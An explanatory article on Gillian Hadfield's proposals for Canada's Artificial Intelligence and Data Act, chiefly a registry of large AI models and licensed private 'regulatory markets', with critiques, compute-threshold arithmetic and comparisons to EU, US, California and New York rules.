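# Gillian Hadfield's proposals for Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act: a registry of large AI models and regulatory markets

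## The bill and Hadfield's brief of November 2023

The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) was a proposed Canadian law on the commercial development and use of artificial intelligence. The federal government introduced it in June 2022 as Part 3 of Bill C-27, the Digital Charter Implementation Act, which also contained a new consumer privacy law and a tribunal for privacy cases. In April 2023 the House of Commons referred the bill to its Standing Committee on Industry and Technology (INDU). The bill died in January 2025.

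On 6 November 2023 Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of law and economics who then directed the Schwartz Reisman Institute for Technology and Society at the University of Toronto, sent INDU her *Submission to the Standing Committee on Industry and Technology* (2023), a ten-page brief with six recommendations. She testified the following January. Two of her ideas went well beyond anything in the bill. One was a registry in which developers of the largest AI models would have to enter basic facts about them. The other was a system of "regulatory markets", in which government would license private regulators and companies would have to hire one.

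### What the bill would have done

AIDA's main duties would have fallen on people responsible for a "high-impact system". Under the text published by the Parliament of Canada, this included anyone who designed or developed such a system, made it available or managed its operation in the course of international or interprovincial trade. People responsible for any AI system would first have had to assess whether it was high-impact. If it was, they would have had to take measures against the risks of harm or biased output, monitor whether those measures worked, and notify the minister if the system caused material harm or was likely to. Companies that offered or ran the system would also have had to publish a plain-language description of it. A company that broke these rules could have been fined up to the greater of $10 million and 3% of its gross global revenue.

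The bill also created criminal offences with heavier penalties. A company could be fined up to $25 million or 5% of revenue, and an individual could be imprisoned for up to five years less a day. One offence was releasing a system that then caused someone serious physical or psychological harm, if whoever released it knew that such harm was likely or was reckless about the risk.

Throughout the bill, "harm" meant only physical or psychological harm to an individual, damage to an individual's property, or economic loss to an individual. Even the fraud offence, which required an intent to defraud the public, applied only where an individual suffered substantial economic loss. "Biased output", the other risk that companies had to manage, meant output that unjustifiably disadvantaged an individual on a ground of discrimination that the Canadian Human Rights Act prohibits.

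The bill barely defined "high-impact system". It left the criteria to regulations that the federal cabinet would write after the law passed. Those regulations would also define material harm and set out what mitigation measures had to involve. The Government of Canada's *Canada Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (Companion document)* gave a timetable: six months of consultation, twelve months of drafting, three months of consultation on the draft, and three more before the first rules took effect. The rules would therefore take effect at least two years after Royal Assent, the final step in passing a law. The same document listed factors the government would weigh, such as the severity of the potential harm, the scale of use and whether people could realistically opt out. A company building a hiring tool could gather that the government was interested in such tools, but could not find out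 what it would have to do.

### The minister's two letters

François-Philippe Champagne, the minister responsible for the bill, appeared before INDU on 26 September 2023 and said that the government would consider amendments. He outlined them in a letter of 3 October from his department, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (2023). The biggest change was to replace the open definition of a high-impact system with a list of uses. A system would qualify if at least one of its intended uses fell into one of seven classes:

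- decisions about employment, such as hiring, pay and dismissal
- decisions about whether to provide services to a person, of what type, at what cost and in what order
- biometric identification (except to confirm someone's identity with their consent) and biometric assessment of behaviour or state of mind
- moderation and ranking of content on online platforms, including search engines and social media
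- health care and emergency services, apart from medical devices, which other law already covered
- decisions by courts and administrative bodies about a party before them
- assistance to police and other peace officers in law enforcement

The letter also proposed separate duties for general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT, a clearer division of duties between those who build a system and those who run it, a stronger commissioner, and alignment with the European Union's AI Act and with other advanced economies.

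The text of the amendments reached the committee on 28 November, in a second letter from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (2023) that included a guide to them. Champagne wrote that the most consistent request from stakeholders and parliamentarians had been for more clarity, and the new text added much more detail to the statute. For example, a qualified third party would have to assess a general-purpose system's compliance before it first went on the market. Its supplier would have to make "best efforts" to ensure that the public could recognize its output as AI-generated. An operator who found that a system had caused serious harm would have to stop it until better safeguards were in place, and report to the commissioner. But many of the new clauses still left their substance to regulations, and the cabinet could add or remove classes of high-impact use.

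*Proposed Amendments to Part 3 of Bill C-27* (2023), a marked-up comparison by the law firm Deeth Williams Wall, shows that the amendments rewrote the definition of high-impact systems but not the definition of harm. In its guide, the department acknowledged that general-purpose systems pose "societal-scale risks", and the amendments would require the cabinet to consider effects on the economy and society before changing the list of uses. But the duty to mitigate still concerned "harm or biased output", and harm still meant harm to an individual.

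Hadfield wrote between the two letters, so she could respond only to the first. She noted that the text of the amendments on international alignment was not yet available. Some of what she criticized looks milder in the November wording.

### Hadfield's position

Hadfield signed the brief as a professor of law and strategic management and as director of her institute, and introduced herself as a member of the Canadian AI Advisory Council, the government's advisory body on AI. Four months earlier, she had written *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (2023) with Cuéllar and O'Reilly for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank. Its author note describes her as "an independent policy adviser to OpenAI since 2018". The November brief does not list OpenAI among her affiliations, and neither document shows whether she still held the role that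 month.

She wanted Parliament to enact AIDA "as soon as possible", and she also thought that it had "critical flaws". Hadfield made six recommendations:

1. Amend AIDA to address systemic harms, and create a registry of large AI models.
2. Use safe harbours (time-limited protection from liability for organizations that meet stated conditions) and regulatory markets to make the law flexible in practice.
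3. Define high-impact systems by their degree of impact, whatever the sector.
4. Seek mutual recognition with trade partners instead of alignment with the EU in particular.
5. Keep the Artificial Intelligence and Data Commissioner as an appointee of the minister.
6. Keep most of the detail in regulations.

The last four largely defend the 2022 design, either against the changes in Champagne's October letter or against critics who wanted the commissioner to be more independent.

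**High impact by degree.** Hadfield argued that a list of sectors covers some uses of AI that are not high-impact and misses others that are. The minister's list did not include education. Grammar checkers and predictive text in schools are probably harmless enough to leave out, but replacing teachers or tutors with chatbots could damage a child's development, especially if only some groups of students got the chatbots. The list did include health care, where software that makes important decisions about patients with little professional oversight could well be high-impact, but software that manages appointments is not obviously so. She also suspected that the choice of sectors depends on what is in the news. The EU's draft included credit scoring, a prominent topic, but not housing. Legislators can add what a list omits, though she expected a fight each time. She thought it was harder to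 fix a list that covers too much, because it discourages useful products across a whole sector.

According to the November guide, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada intended the obligations to scale with risk, so a low-risk use within a listed class would need very little mitigation. That would help the vendor of appointment software only somewhat. If its product counted as a use "relating to health care", which seems likely, the vendor would still have to assess its impacts, write an operating manual and maintain an accountability framework. Under Hadfield's alternative, somebody would have to decide how much impact is "high", and until then a company would know less about its position than it would from a list. The factors in the government's companion document come close to such a test of degree, and they had left businesses asking for clarity.

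Under mutual recognition, each country treats a product that complies with the other's rules as complying with its own. Hadfield compared this to driver's licences. Someone with an Ontario licence can drive in Germany or Brazil without a new test because those countries trust Ontario's licensing. She preferred mutual recognition to matching the EU's legislation, partly because Canadian policymakers had had no substantive input into the EU's law, which she saw as more concerned with preventing harm and less with supporting innovation than Canada's approach. Her other reason was that provisions copied into a statute are slow to change. A short clause could instead let the minister designate the jurisdictions whose rules Canada would accept, much as the federal government can already treat a province's privacy law as "substantially similar" to its own.

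Such a clause would not be enough to give Canadian companies access to Europe, because the EU would also have to recognize Canadian rules in return. Hadfield envisaged negotiations, but she did not discuss why the EU, a much larger market, would accept a lighter regime as equivalent. The threat to Canadian sovereignty was also smaller than her language suggests. The October letter referred to targeted changes to key definitions, and the new definition of an AI system followed that of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), of which Canada is a member.

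Under the original bill, the minister could appoint a senior department official as commissioner and delegate enforcement powers to them. Critics wanted an independent officer of Parliament. Hadfield disagreed, arguing that enforcing AI rules means trading off economic, social and political interests, and that elected governments should answer for those choices. She also feared that an independent commissioner with a protective mandate would focus on AI's harms and neglect its benefits. If Parliament made the commissioner independent anyway, she wanted the mandate to include promoting AI innovation and use.

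A month later, the journalist Erica Ifill argued the opposite before the committee. According to the House of Commons of Canada's *Témoignages* (2023), the French record of the 5 December hearing, she objected that a commissioner whose powers depend on the minister's discretion cannot enforce the law independently. The department's own guide reports a more specific concern, that the ministry that would regulate AI companies also had the job of promoting economic development. Hadfield's argument about democratic accountability does not really answer this concern, because a minister can be accountable to voters and still have a conflict of interest. The November amendments took a middle course. The commissioner would stay inside the department but would hold investigative powers directly, including the power to enter premises and test systems, and would have to refuse a minister's request for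 an audit if there were no reasonable grounds for one. The minister would keep the power to order companies to take remedial action.

Hadfield thought it would be a mistake to move more detail from regulations into the statute. Expert agencies can write technical regulations, and a government can amend them without going back to Parliament, where AIDA had by then spent nearly a year and a half. This is in some tension with her second recommendation, in which she complained that two years of regulation-writing would leave companies uncertain about the rules and that later updates would probably be slow too. Her solution was for early regulations to create safe harbours while the fuller rules were being prepared.

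### Individual and systemic harm

Hadfield thought that systemic harms, meaning damage to a market, an institution or society as a whole, were large and severe enough that the law itself should address them, rather than leaving them to regulations. Her simplest contrast is between a person who loses money and a market that becomes unstable.

Hadfield's main example was trading algorithms. Many firms let software buy and sell securities, and she warned that interactions between these programs could destabilize Canadian financial markets, a concern she said the Ontario Securities Commission had recently raised in a report. This could happen even if every program worked as its owner intended. One program might sell because prices are falling, which would push prices down further and lead other programs to sell too. Her other examples were elaborate frauds that reduce investors' confidence, machine-written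 falsehoods that undermine trust in democratic institutions, and attacks on critical infrastructure.

AIDA would have dealt poorly with the trading case. Its definition of harm covered some of the damage, since investors who lost money in a crash would have suffered "economic loss to an individual". But the duty to mitigate covered risks from the use of "the system", one system at a time, and the danger in this case comes from many systems acting together. It is also unclear whether the minister's seven classes would have included trading software.

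The government could reply that AIDA already addressed harm to groups as well as individuals. In its companion document, the government noted that a harm is more severe when it falls on whole groups, and that companies would have to look for bias before it harmed historically marginalized communities on a large scale. Even so, Ifill told the committee that the definition of harm was too individualized to capture damage to communities. She and Hadfield thus criticized the same clause for different reasons, since Ifill spoke of groups that suffer discrimination and Hadfield mainly of markets, elections and national security.

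Hadfield asked Parliament to widen the definition of a high-impact system to include AI likely to cause systemic harm, but she did not ask it to change the definition of harm. Under the bill's original wording, a trading program could then have counted as high-impact because it threatened the market, but its developer would still have had to mitigate only bias and harm to individuals. The registry, the other half of her first recommendation, avoided this problem because the duty to register would depend on a model's size and capabilities. The government could learn that a model existed without anyone first having to show a risk of individual or systemic harm.

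## The registry of large AI models, from 2023 to 2026

In their July 2023 article for the Carnegie Endowment, Hadfield and colleagues proposed the registry to governments in general, with examples mostly from the United States. Hadfield's brief reused the design and much of the wording, and still reflects its American origin in places. The article suggested three US departments that could run the registry, and noted that existing federal laws on export controls and sensitive information might allow it to start without new legislation. The brief kept the remark about federal laws but did not name a Canadian law that would allow this or a Canadian department that could run the registry. It also added a week-old precedent, President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023, which required developers of very large models to report to the US government and share the results of their safety tests.

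### How it would work

The *Submission to the Standing Committee on Industry and Technology* proposes that the government set a threshold of size and capability and require developers to register any model above it. Developers would disclose in confidence the model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities. They would not hand over the model or the data files, so someone who hacked the registry would get only descriptions, though Hadfield still wanted strong security.

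A developer that made inadequate or deceptive disclosures would at least lose its registration. This would be a severe penalty, because Hadfield also wanted to make it unlawful for developers or their customers to deploy or use an unregistered model. A bank building a service on the successor to GPT-4, for example, would have to check that OpenAI had registered the model, and OpenAI would lose the sale if it had not. Customers would do much of the enforcement, so the government would need fewer inspectors.

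Customers would first have to know which models needed registration, which depends on facts that developers often keep secret. In *AI Model Registries* (2024), a much fuller design, McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, including Hadfield, proposed a public search page where anyone could check whether a model was registered. They also expected developers to guarantee to large clients that a model was either registered or exempt. Everything else would stay confidential. Developers that broke the rules would pay fines, preferably set as a share of annual turnover so that they would matter to a large company without ruining a small one.

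Registration would bring no other duties for now. Hadfield reasoned that existing laws already prohibit many of the worst things people could do with these models. But she also called registration a key step towards a licensing regime, in which developers would need permission to operate. McKernon and colleagues ruled out licensing as part of the registry and denied that it was a "foot in the door" for excessive regulation. But their list of what a registry could later support includes licensing, audits and mandatory off-switches, so a company would have some reason to worry about what might follow registration.

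### Why governments would want one

In 2023 governments knew only what developers chose to tell them about the most powerful models. Hadfield thought this was risky and undemocratic, since it let executives who must serve their shareholders decide how fast to release a technology and what harm to accept in return for its benefits. A registry would tell officials who was building such models. It would also help them enforce existing laws, such as export controls, and give the civil service a core of people who understood the technology. The Carnegie article added that most developers who complied would mean no harm, so refusing to register would itself be a reason for law enforcement to look more closely.

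Hadfield also pointed out that registration is routine elsewhere. Corporations, securities dealers, companies that handle nuclear material and laboratories that work with dangerous pathogens all register with the government. These registers often come with other checks. The US program for dangerous pathogens and toxins, for example, also inspects laboratories and runs background checks on key people, according to McKernon and colleagues. The brief proposed no inspections, so the government would mostly have to rely on developers' own accounts of how they trained their models.

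Confidentiality weakens the democratic argument. The brief promised basic insights to the public as well as the government. But Hadfield testified that only governments would see what developers disclosed, according to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology's *Evidence* (2024), the official transcript. Citizens would then depend on officials to tell them what mattered. The Carnegie article defended this secrecy on the grounds that some commercial details deserved protection, so that companies would keep innovating. It contrasted this approach with the EU's draft AI Act, which would have put details of such models in a public database.

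### What a threshold would catch

The brief put the threshold near and slightly above the capabilities of GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model, but gave no number. It suggested measuring size by parameters (the adjustable values inside a model) or by training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used in training). OpenAI had published neither figure for GPT-4, so a regulator would have had to ask the company for them to set the threshold.

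A later model can illustrate how a compute threshold works. A common estimate is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a piece of one. For each token, a parameter accounts for about two operations when the model makes its prediction, and about four more when the training program works out how to correct it. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

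6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations

This is above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, at which the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, but below the threshold of 10²⁶ in Biden's order. Meta would have crossed the higher threshold if it had trained the same model on about 41 trillion tokens.

McKernon and colleagues did suggest numbers, which they chose to exclude every model released before 2024 and to catch the next generation. A developer would have to register a model that met any one of these conditions:

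- at least 10²⁶ operations in training
- at least 10¹⁴ training tokens
- at least 10¹² parameters active while the model runs
- at least 10²³ operations in training, if the developer used mainly data from a high-risk field or if someone has shown that the model makes dangerous work in such a field easier

The high-risk fields include nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, and a model's ability to copy or improve itself. Llama 3.1 405B is below the registration thresholds for total compute, tokens and active parameters. Meta would have to register it only if someone showed, for example, that it made cyber-attacks easier.

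Any fixed threshold goes out of date quickly. McKernon and colleagues cite estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability halves every eight to nine months. GPT-4 came out in March 2023. If that rate held for the 45 months to December 2026, developers could now match GPT-4 with between a thirtieth and a fiftieth of the compute. A threshold fixed slightly above GPT-4's capabilities would therefore cover every leading company's flagship model and many small, cheap models that no government urgently needs to know about. Fixing the threshold at GPT-4's training compute instead would miss many of the small models, including some that are better than GPT-4 at mathematics and programming. Someone would have to keep updating the threshold, and the brief did not assign that job to anyone.

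### Evasion and small models

Todd Bailey testified alongside Hadfield before the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology on 29 January 2024. He was the chief intellectual property officer of Scale AI, a Canadian industry cluster that supports AI projects in business and is unrelated to the American company of the same name. According to the transcript, he discussed the threshold in Biden's order and rules for general-purpose systems. He did not criticize the registry by name, but his objections apply to any registry with a threshold. He predicted that developers would stay just below the threshold, much as liquor stores cluster at the border of a county that bans alcohol. He also said that smaller models could do some of the same harm as large ones, and perhaps worse.

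The liquor-store comparison seems wrong for the leading developers. They compete on capability, and under Hadfield's scheme crossing the threshold would require some paperwork, while staying below it could mean selling a weaker model. If registration turned into licensing, they would have more reason to stay below. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, expected the most powerful models to pass any compute threshold set at that time within a few years. They worried more about how companies would count compute, including whether to include the operations used to generate artificial training data and how to treat a training run that fails and has to restart from an earlier point. A company near the threshold would have an incentive to choose the counting method that kept it below.

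Bailey was right about small models. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that works through a problem before answering. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that it could outperform many frontier models in mathematics and coding, and that it almost certainly fell below the 10²⁶ training-compute threshold in a Californian bill of that year. Such models also do better with more computing time to answer a question, which training compute does not measure.

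Hadfield's threshold might still have covered such a model, because the brief defined it by size "and capabilities". But the brief did not make clear whether a model had to exceed both. If so, a small but dangerous model would not have to be registered. McKernon and colleagues made any one condition sufficient, and set a threshold for high-risk fields a thousand times lower than their general one. But they thought existing tests of capability were too poor to rely on, and they did not want to require developers to run any. A developer that never tested its model for dangerous abilities could therefore avoid registration, unless the training data showed that the model should be registered or somebody else ran the tests.

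Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate companies instead of models. Their rules would apply to any developer that spent more than a certain amount on AI research or computing. A large laboratory could not avoid the rules by releasing small models, but a small company with one dangerous model could still fall below the spending threshold.

### Foreign developers and open weights

Canada cannot easily fine a company in California or China, where most of the largest models are made. The ban on unregistered models gets around this, since a foreign developer would have to register to serve Canadian customers, but a developer may not want those customers enough to register. Bailey reminded the committee that Canada is a small market and warned that it could get "cut off" if its rules did not match those elsewhere. McKernon and colleagues suggested mutual recognition of registrations, so that registering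 in Canada would add almost no burden. That would help only once Canada's main trading partners had registries too.

Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are a harder problem. If the government cancelled such a model's registration, the copies would still exist. McKernon and colleagues note that there is no single point of access to shut off. A ban on use could keep the model out of mainstream products, because most companies obey the law, but it would do little to stop a criminal with a downloaded copy.

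The ban could also create problems for honest users. If a Chinese laboratory published a model above the threshold and never registered it in Canada, a Toronto start-up that downloaded the model and built on it would be breaking the law. The start-up could not register the model itself because it would not know how the laboratory had trained it. Bailey told MPs that hundreds of open-source language models already existed, from people and companies that do not necessarily have a department to deal with regulation. McKernon and colleagues tried to limit the work by letting developers register similar models as one family. A new version would generally need a full entry only if it exceeded the family's best by around 20% in size, compute, training data or a dangerous capability. Developers would also update their entries twice a year.

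### Hadfield's 2026 version

Hadfield, by then at Johns Hopkins University, returned to the registry in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (2026), an article for the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. She borrows from the scholar James Scott the idea of "legibility", that a state can tax or regulate only what it can identify. This is why states came to record surnames, land and companies. She thinks most AI before ChatGPT was legible because it sat inside a product or process, such as a credit decision, that belonged to an identifiable business. A general-purpose model is not tied to a particular product or process. Outside researchers also cannot take it apart as they could a car, or afford to build their own copy for experiments.

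Hadfield explains that the threshold, set just above GPT-4, marked the point where governments could no longer see what developers were doing, and was not an estimate of when models become dangerous. Her best answer to Bailey is probably that a registry meant only to inform officials about the most advanced models does not need to cover every harmful small model. It would leave those to other laws.

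She also specified that developers would have to disclose what tests they had run and what risks they knew of. Only commercial buyers would have to check that a model was registered, whereas the Carnegie article had included individuals. Software might do the checking, perhaps every time a customer's program sent a request to the model. The government could then use registration as an "off-switch". For example, if one developer reported a dangerous capability that others had not yet tested for, officials could suspend a model's registration, and its customers would have to stop using it.

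The off-switch is hard to reconcile with Hadfield's assurance that registration would require only disclosure. A government that can halt a model because of what the model can do is applying a safety standard, even if no law states the standard. A developer could disclose everything honestly and still lose its market. Such a power might be worth having in an emergency, but it is much closer to licensing than to registration. A law that created it would need to specify who decides and how a developer could appeal.

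Hadfield leaves open whether a business that downloads an open-weight model for internal use should have to check that the model is registered. She adds that open-weight models did not count as frontier models at the time because they were considerably smaller than GPT-4. This reason was weak by late 2026, when the best open-weight models were far more capable than GPT-4.

### What governments required instead

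Biden's order came closest to the registry, but McKernon and colleagues report that it also covered training that was still under way or only planned. Their registry would require an entry only before public release, so a company could use a powerful model internally for months without telling anyone. They accepted this gap because earlier registration would be more work for developers and produce less reliable information. The government may not have learned much from the order, since McKernon and colleagues knew of no model that had reached 10²⁶ operations by September 2024. President Trump repealed the order in January 2025.

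The EU's AI Act requires the most technical detail. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to keep documentation that includes the architecture and number of parameters, which regulators can request. California relies more on publication. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026 according to the law firm Alston & Bird, requires developers to publish a report on each new frontier model and large developers to also publish a safety framework.

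New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act requires the same frameworks and reports, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, and according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| Scheme | What developers tell the government | What they publish |
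|---|---|---|
| Hadfield's brief (never enacted) | Size, training methods, training data, known capabilities | Not specified |
| Biden's order (repealed) | Training plans, ownership and security of the model's weights, safety-test results | Nothing |
| EU | Notice of models above 10²⁵ operations; technical documentation on request | Summary of training data |
| California | Serious safety incidents; summaries of risks from internal use | Safety framework; report on each new model |
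| New York (from January 2027) | Company's identity and ownership; serious safety incidents | Safety framework; report on each new model |

Of the three, only New York calls its scheme registration. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that a new state office has opened registration and that large developers have until 1 January to register. According to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), the duty applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations whose annual revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million. These companies register themselves rather than their models, filing a statement that Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* says gives their identity, contact details and, if they are privately or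 closely held, ownership.

None of these laws requires businesses to check that a general-purpose model is registered before using it. Hadfield meant to enforce her scheme mainly through that check, and her scheme would also have barred companies from selling unregistered models. New York relies on fines instead. AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* gives the penalty for failing to file as $1,000 a day, so a company that ignored the requirement for a whole year would owe $365,000, less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company covered.

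## Safe harbours and regulatory markets, from 2017 to 2026

With a registry, the government would have known which large models existed, but a bank that wanted to use an AI system to decide on loans would still not have known what the law required of it. In her second recommendation, Hadfield addressed this by proposing safe harbours, which would give companies some certainty while the government wrote its regulations, and regulatory markets, in which licensed private bodies would do much of the everyday work of regulation.

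### Two gaps in existing regulation

Hadfield introduced regulatory markets in her book *Rules for a Flat World* (2017) as a response to the complexity of the global economy. She and Jack Clark, who then worked at OpenAI, applied the idea to AI in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020), first released in December 2019. They used the example of protecting commercial drones from attacks that fool their AI models. They wrote a new version in 2023, which the law journal *Jurimetrics* published in 2026. By then Clark was at Anthropic, which he had co-founded. Hadfield had also listed OpenAI among her affiliations on the first paper, so both authors had ties to a company their scheme would regulate. But they argued against self-regulation, which would probably have been easier for OpenAI.

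In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) argue that governments face a "technical deficit". Legislators can require an AI system to be fair or safe, but they struggle to turn that into tests an engineer could run. Most governments have therefore left the details to bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose committees consist mainly of engineers from the companies that will use the standards. Hadfield and Clark think this creates a "democratic deficit", because the engineers end up making political choices. They contrast AI with steam boilers, for which the private Franklin Institute wrote safety standards in 1836. It did not matter much that nobody had elected the institute, because everyone agreed that boilers should not explode. With AI, people disagree about what counts as fair treatment by an algorithm.

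Hadfield and Clark add that ISO has not closed the technical gap either. Under its main standard for managing AI, a company must set its own objectives, such as fairness, and document how it pursues them, but the standard does not explain how to measure fairness. The public cannot easily check any of this. Hadfield and Clark paid about $2,500 for fourteen ISO standards on AI, under a licence that forbade them to share the texts.

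China is a partial counterexample. Its national standards body requires a generative model to refuse at least 95% of the test questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. Hadfield and Clark note that the effect on the quality and cost of Chinese systems is unknown. Still, a government can evidently get precise tests written when it wants them, though choosing good tests may be harder.

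### How the two schemes would work

A safe harbour is an optional test that, for a limited time, protects a company that passes it from liability. The *Submission to the Standing Committee on Industry and Technology* gives the example of testing whether a decision-making system is equally accurate across a defined set of demographic groups. The test could also be a procedure, such as an impact assessment. A company that finds the test too strict can skip it and manage its legal risk as usual. Hadfield wanted the first safe harbours only where officials were confident of preventing most of the harm, and she expected the boundaries to change over time.

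If the test misses a problem, a person harmed by a compliant system might have no claim against the company. The brief does not specify whether the protection would apply only under AIDA or also under other laws, such as human rights legislation.

A regulatory market is compulsory and has more parts:

1. The government sets an outcome through its usual policymaking. This could be a number, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, or a principle, such as maintaining public confidence in road safety.
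2. Private organizations apply for licences by showing that their methods achieve the outcome. The government licenses several in each field.
3. Each company that the government wants to regulate (a "target") must choose one of these private regulators and pay for its services.
4. The private regulator sets requirements for its clients, monitors them and can fine them. It might also build software for the purpose, such as a program that automatically samples a bank's transactions.
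5. The government audits the results and can suspend, restrict or revoke a regulator's licence.
6. A target that is unhappy with its regulator can switch to another.

Hadfield and Clark want private regulators to compete on price and method, but not on strictness. Many companies would pay for as little oversight as possible if they could. Licensing is meant to prevent this by requiring every regulator to achieve the same outcome. One regulator of self-driving cars might analyse driving data for risky behaviour while another modifies the cars' software, and a manufacturer could pick whichever cost less. Hadfield and Clark hope this competition will draw money and engineers into inventing better methods, which they do not expect governments to do.

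This should work better for numbers than for principles, because two regulators can honestly disagree about what public confidence requires, and companies will tend to prefer the less demanding view.

### A hypothetical lender

Hadfield's brief discusses a company whose model decides who gets a loan. To illustrate with hypothetical figures, suppose the government allows a model's error rates for two groups of applicants to differ by at most 2 percentage points. If a lender's model errs on 8% of group A and 11% of group B, the gap is 3 points and the model fails.

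If the limit is a safe harbour, the lender has no protection yet. It could improve the model until the error rate for group B is no more than 10% and then claim the protection, or it could use the model as it is and risk a court finding that it discriminated.

In a regulatory market, the lender would have to hire a licensed regulator responsible for getting the gap down to 2 points. One regulator might make the lender retrain the model with more data about group B, while another might have staff review doubtful applications. The regulator could fine the lender for refusing. If the lender moved to a cheaper regulator, the limit would still be 2 points. A regulator that tolerated the 3-point gap could lose its licence if the government found out.

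Either scheme needs a well-designed test, which is harder than it looks. The lender could also pass by making the model worse for group A, so that it erred on 9% of that group and 11% of the other. The size of the test matters too. With 1,000 applicants from each group, the standard error of the gap would be:

√(0.08 × 0.92 / 1,000 + 0.11 × 0.89 / 1,000) ≈ 0.013, or 1.3 points

The 95% confidence interval would be about 0.4 to 5.6 points, so the test could not show whether the true gap was above the limit. With 10,000 applicants per group, the interval would be 2.2 to 3.8 points, but a small lender may not have that many. Lenders also rarely learn whether the people they rejected would have repaid.

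A regulatory market also raises the question of whether the limit applies to each lender or to the average across a regulator's clients. If nine lenders had gaps of 1.5 points and one had a gap of 3, the average would be 1.65 and the regulator would pass.

### Facial recognition in three countries

Hadfield and Clark use facial recognition as an example of how private regulators could work across borders. They imagine seven regulators that check whether facial recognition systems treat demographic groups alike. Each country would license the regulators whose methods it trusts.

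| Method | Regulators | Canada | Japan | United Arab Emirates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audits of training data | 1, 2, 3 | Licensed | Licensed | Not licensed |
| Statistical tests of the system in use | 4, 5, 6 | Licensed | Licensed | Licensed |
| Panels of people, similar to juries | 7 | Licensed | Not licensed | Licensed |

A company that hires Regulator 1 can sell in Canada and Japan, and has to follow only that regulator's rules on training data. Hiring Regulator 4 would let it sell in all three countries. A company that prefers Regulator 7 must either give up selling in Japan or hire a second regulator for that market. Each country can still set its own demographic goals, so Canada would get some of the benefits of mutual recognition without accepting another country's standard.

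In practice, smaller countries might have less choice than this suggests. A regulator that only Canada licensed would struggle to attract international companies, so Canada would be under pressure to license whichever regulators the larger markets had chosen. Hadfield and Clark expect some of this pressure, but point out that a country would keep the legal right to reverse its decision. They also think poorer countries could benefit from relying on checks that richer ones had already made.

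### Would companies choose lenient regulators?

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, argues in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026) that private regulators would be too lenient, because they want repeat business from the companies they judge and a company can shop around for a lenient one. He compares this to the period before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies that issued securities chose which credit-rating agency would rate them, which pushed the agencies towards leniency. He doubts that the threat of losing a licence would fix this, because the government would need enough expertise to second-guess the regulators' technical judgments. With that expertise, it would have much less reason to use private regulators.

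Hadfield and Clark anticipated most of this. They reply that the law shielded the rating agencies from liability and that no government body formally supervised them, so the lesson is that private regulators need oversight. They draw a similar lesson from the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX aircraft. Before the crashes, the US aviation regulator had relied heavily on Boeing to certify its own systems and had far too little money to supervise it. They also think that supervising five or ten private regulators would be easier than supervising 1,000 companies, and that these regulators would have a reason to expose rivals that cheat. But they concede that the government would still need its own experts, reliable funding and the will to punish private regulators that fail.

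This reply is stronger when the government can easily measure the outcome. In the loan case, officials could check a sample of decisions without understanding how the regulator had closed the gap. Measuring the outcome would be much harder in another of Hadfield and Clark's examples, in which the government licenses companies to test whether terrorists could use an advanced model to make biological weapons. Such attacks are so rare that officials could not judge the testers by counting them. Hadfield and Clark would have a group of experts assess the testers' methods, but this would take roughly the expertise that Weil thinks would make outsourcing unnecessary. Hadfield and Clark also admit that competition would be hard to sustain if only two or three companies developed a type of AI. A regulator with so few possible clients could lose much of its business by offending one. The scheme therefore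 looks more promising for lending than for the most advanced models.

Weil would instead make AI developers buy liability insurance. An insurer that approved a dangerous system would have to pay for the damage, so it would have a reason to be strict. The government would set the minimum coverage and check that insurers could pay, without having to judge any models. Weil accepts that no insurer could cover the worst catastrophes, and wants public oversight for those. Insurers would also have little reason to worry about declining trust in elections, one of the systemic harms Hadfield wanted the law to address, because they pay only when someone can hold the developer liable.

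### A model of the incentives

*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses game theory to study how a government should pay private regulators. In its model of 50 regulators and 50 AI companies, each regulator decides whether to invest in good detection tools. Investing costs a regulator 1 unit of profit and, in the main simulations, raises its chance of catching an unsafe company from zero to 60%.

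The companies see what their regulator has done and then decide whether to take safety precautions. Skipping precautions speeds up development but risks a disaster. If a regulator catches a company skipping them, it slows that company to half the speed of a safe one. Over time, regulators and companies copy their most successful peers.

Bova and colleagues compared two ways of paying. Under a "bounty", the government pays a regulator only for catching unsafe companies. Under a "vigilant" incentive, it always pays, but takes the money back if the regulator misses an unsafe company. The difference matters most when companies behave safely only if their regulator has invested. With a payment of 1.2 units, a regulator's profit would be:

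| | Regulator invests | Regulator does not invest |
|---|---|---|
| Bounty | −1 | 0 |
| Vigilant incentive | −1 + 1.2 = 0.2 | 0 |

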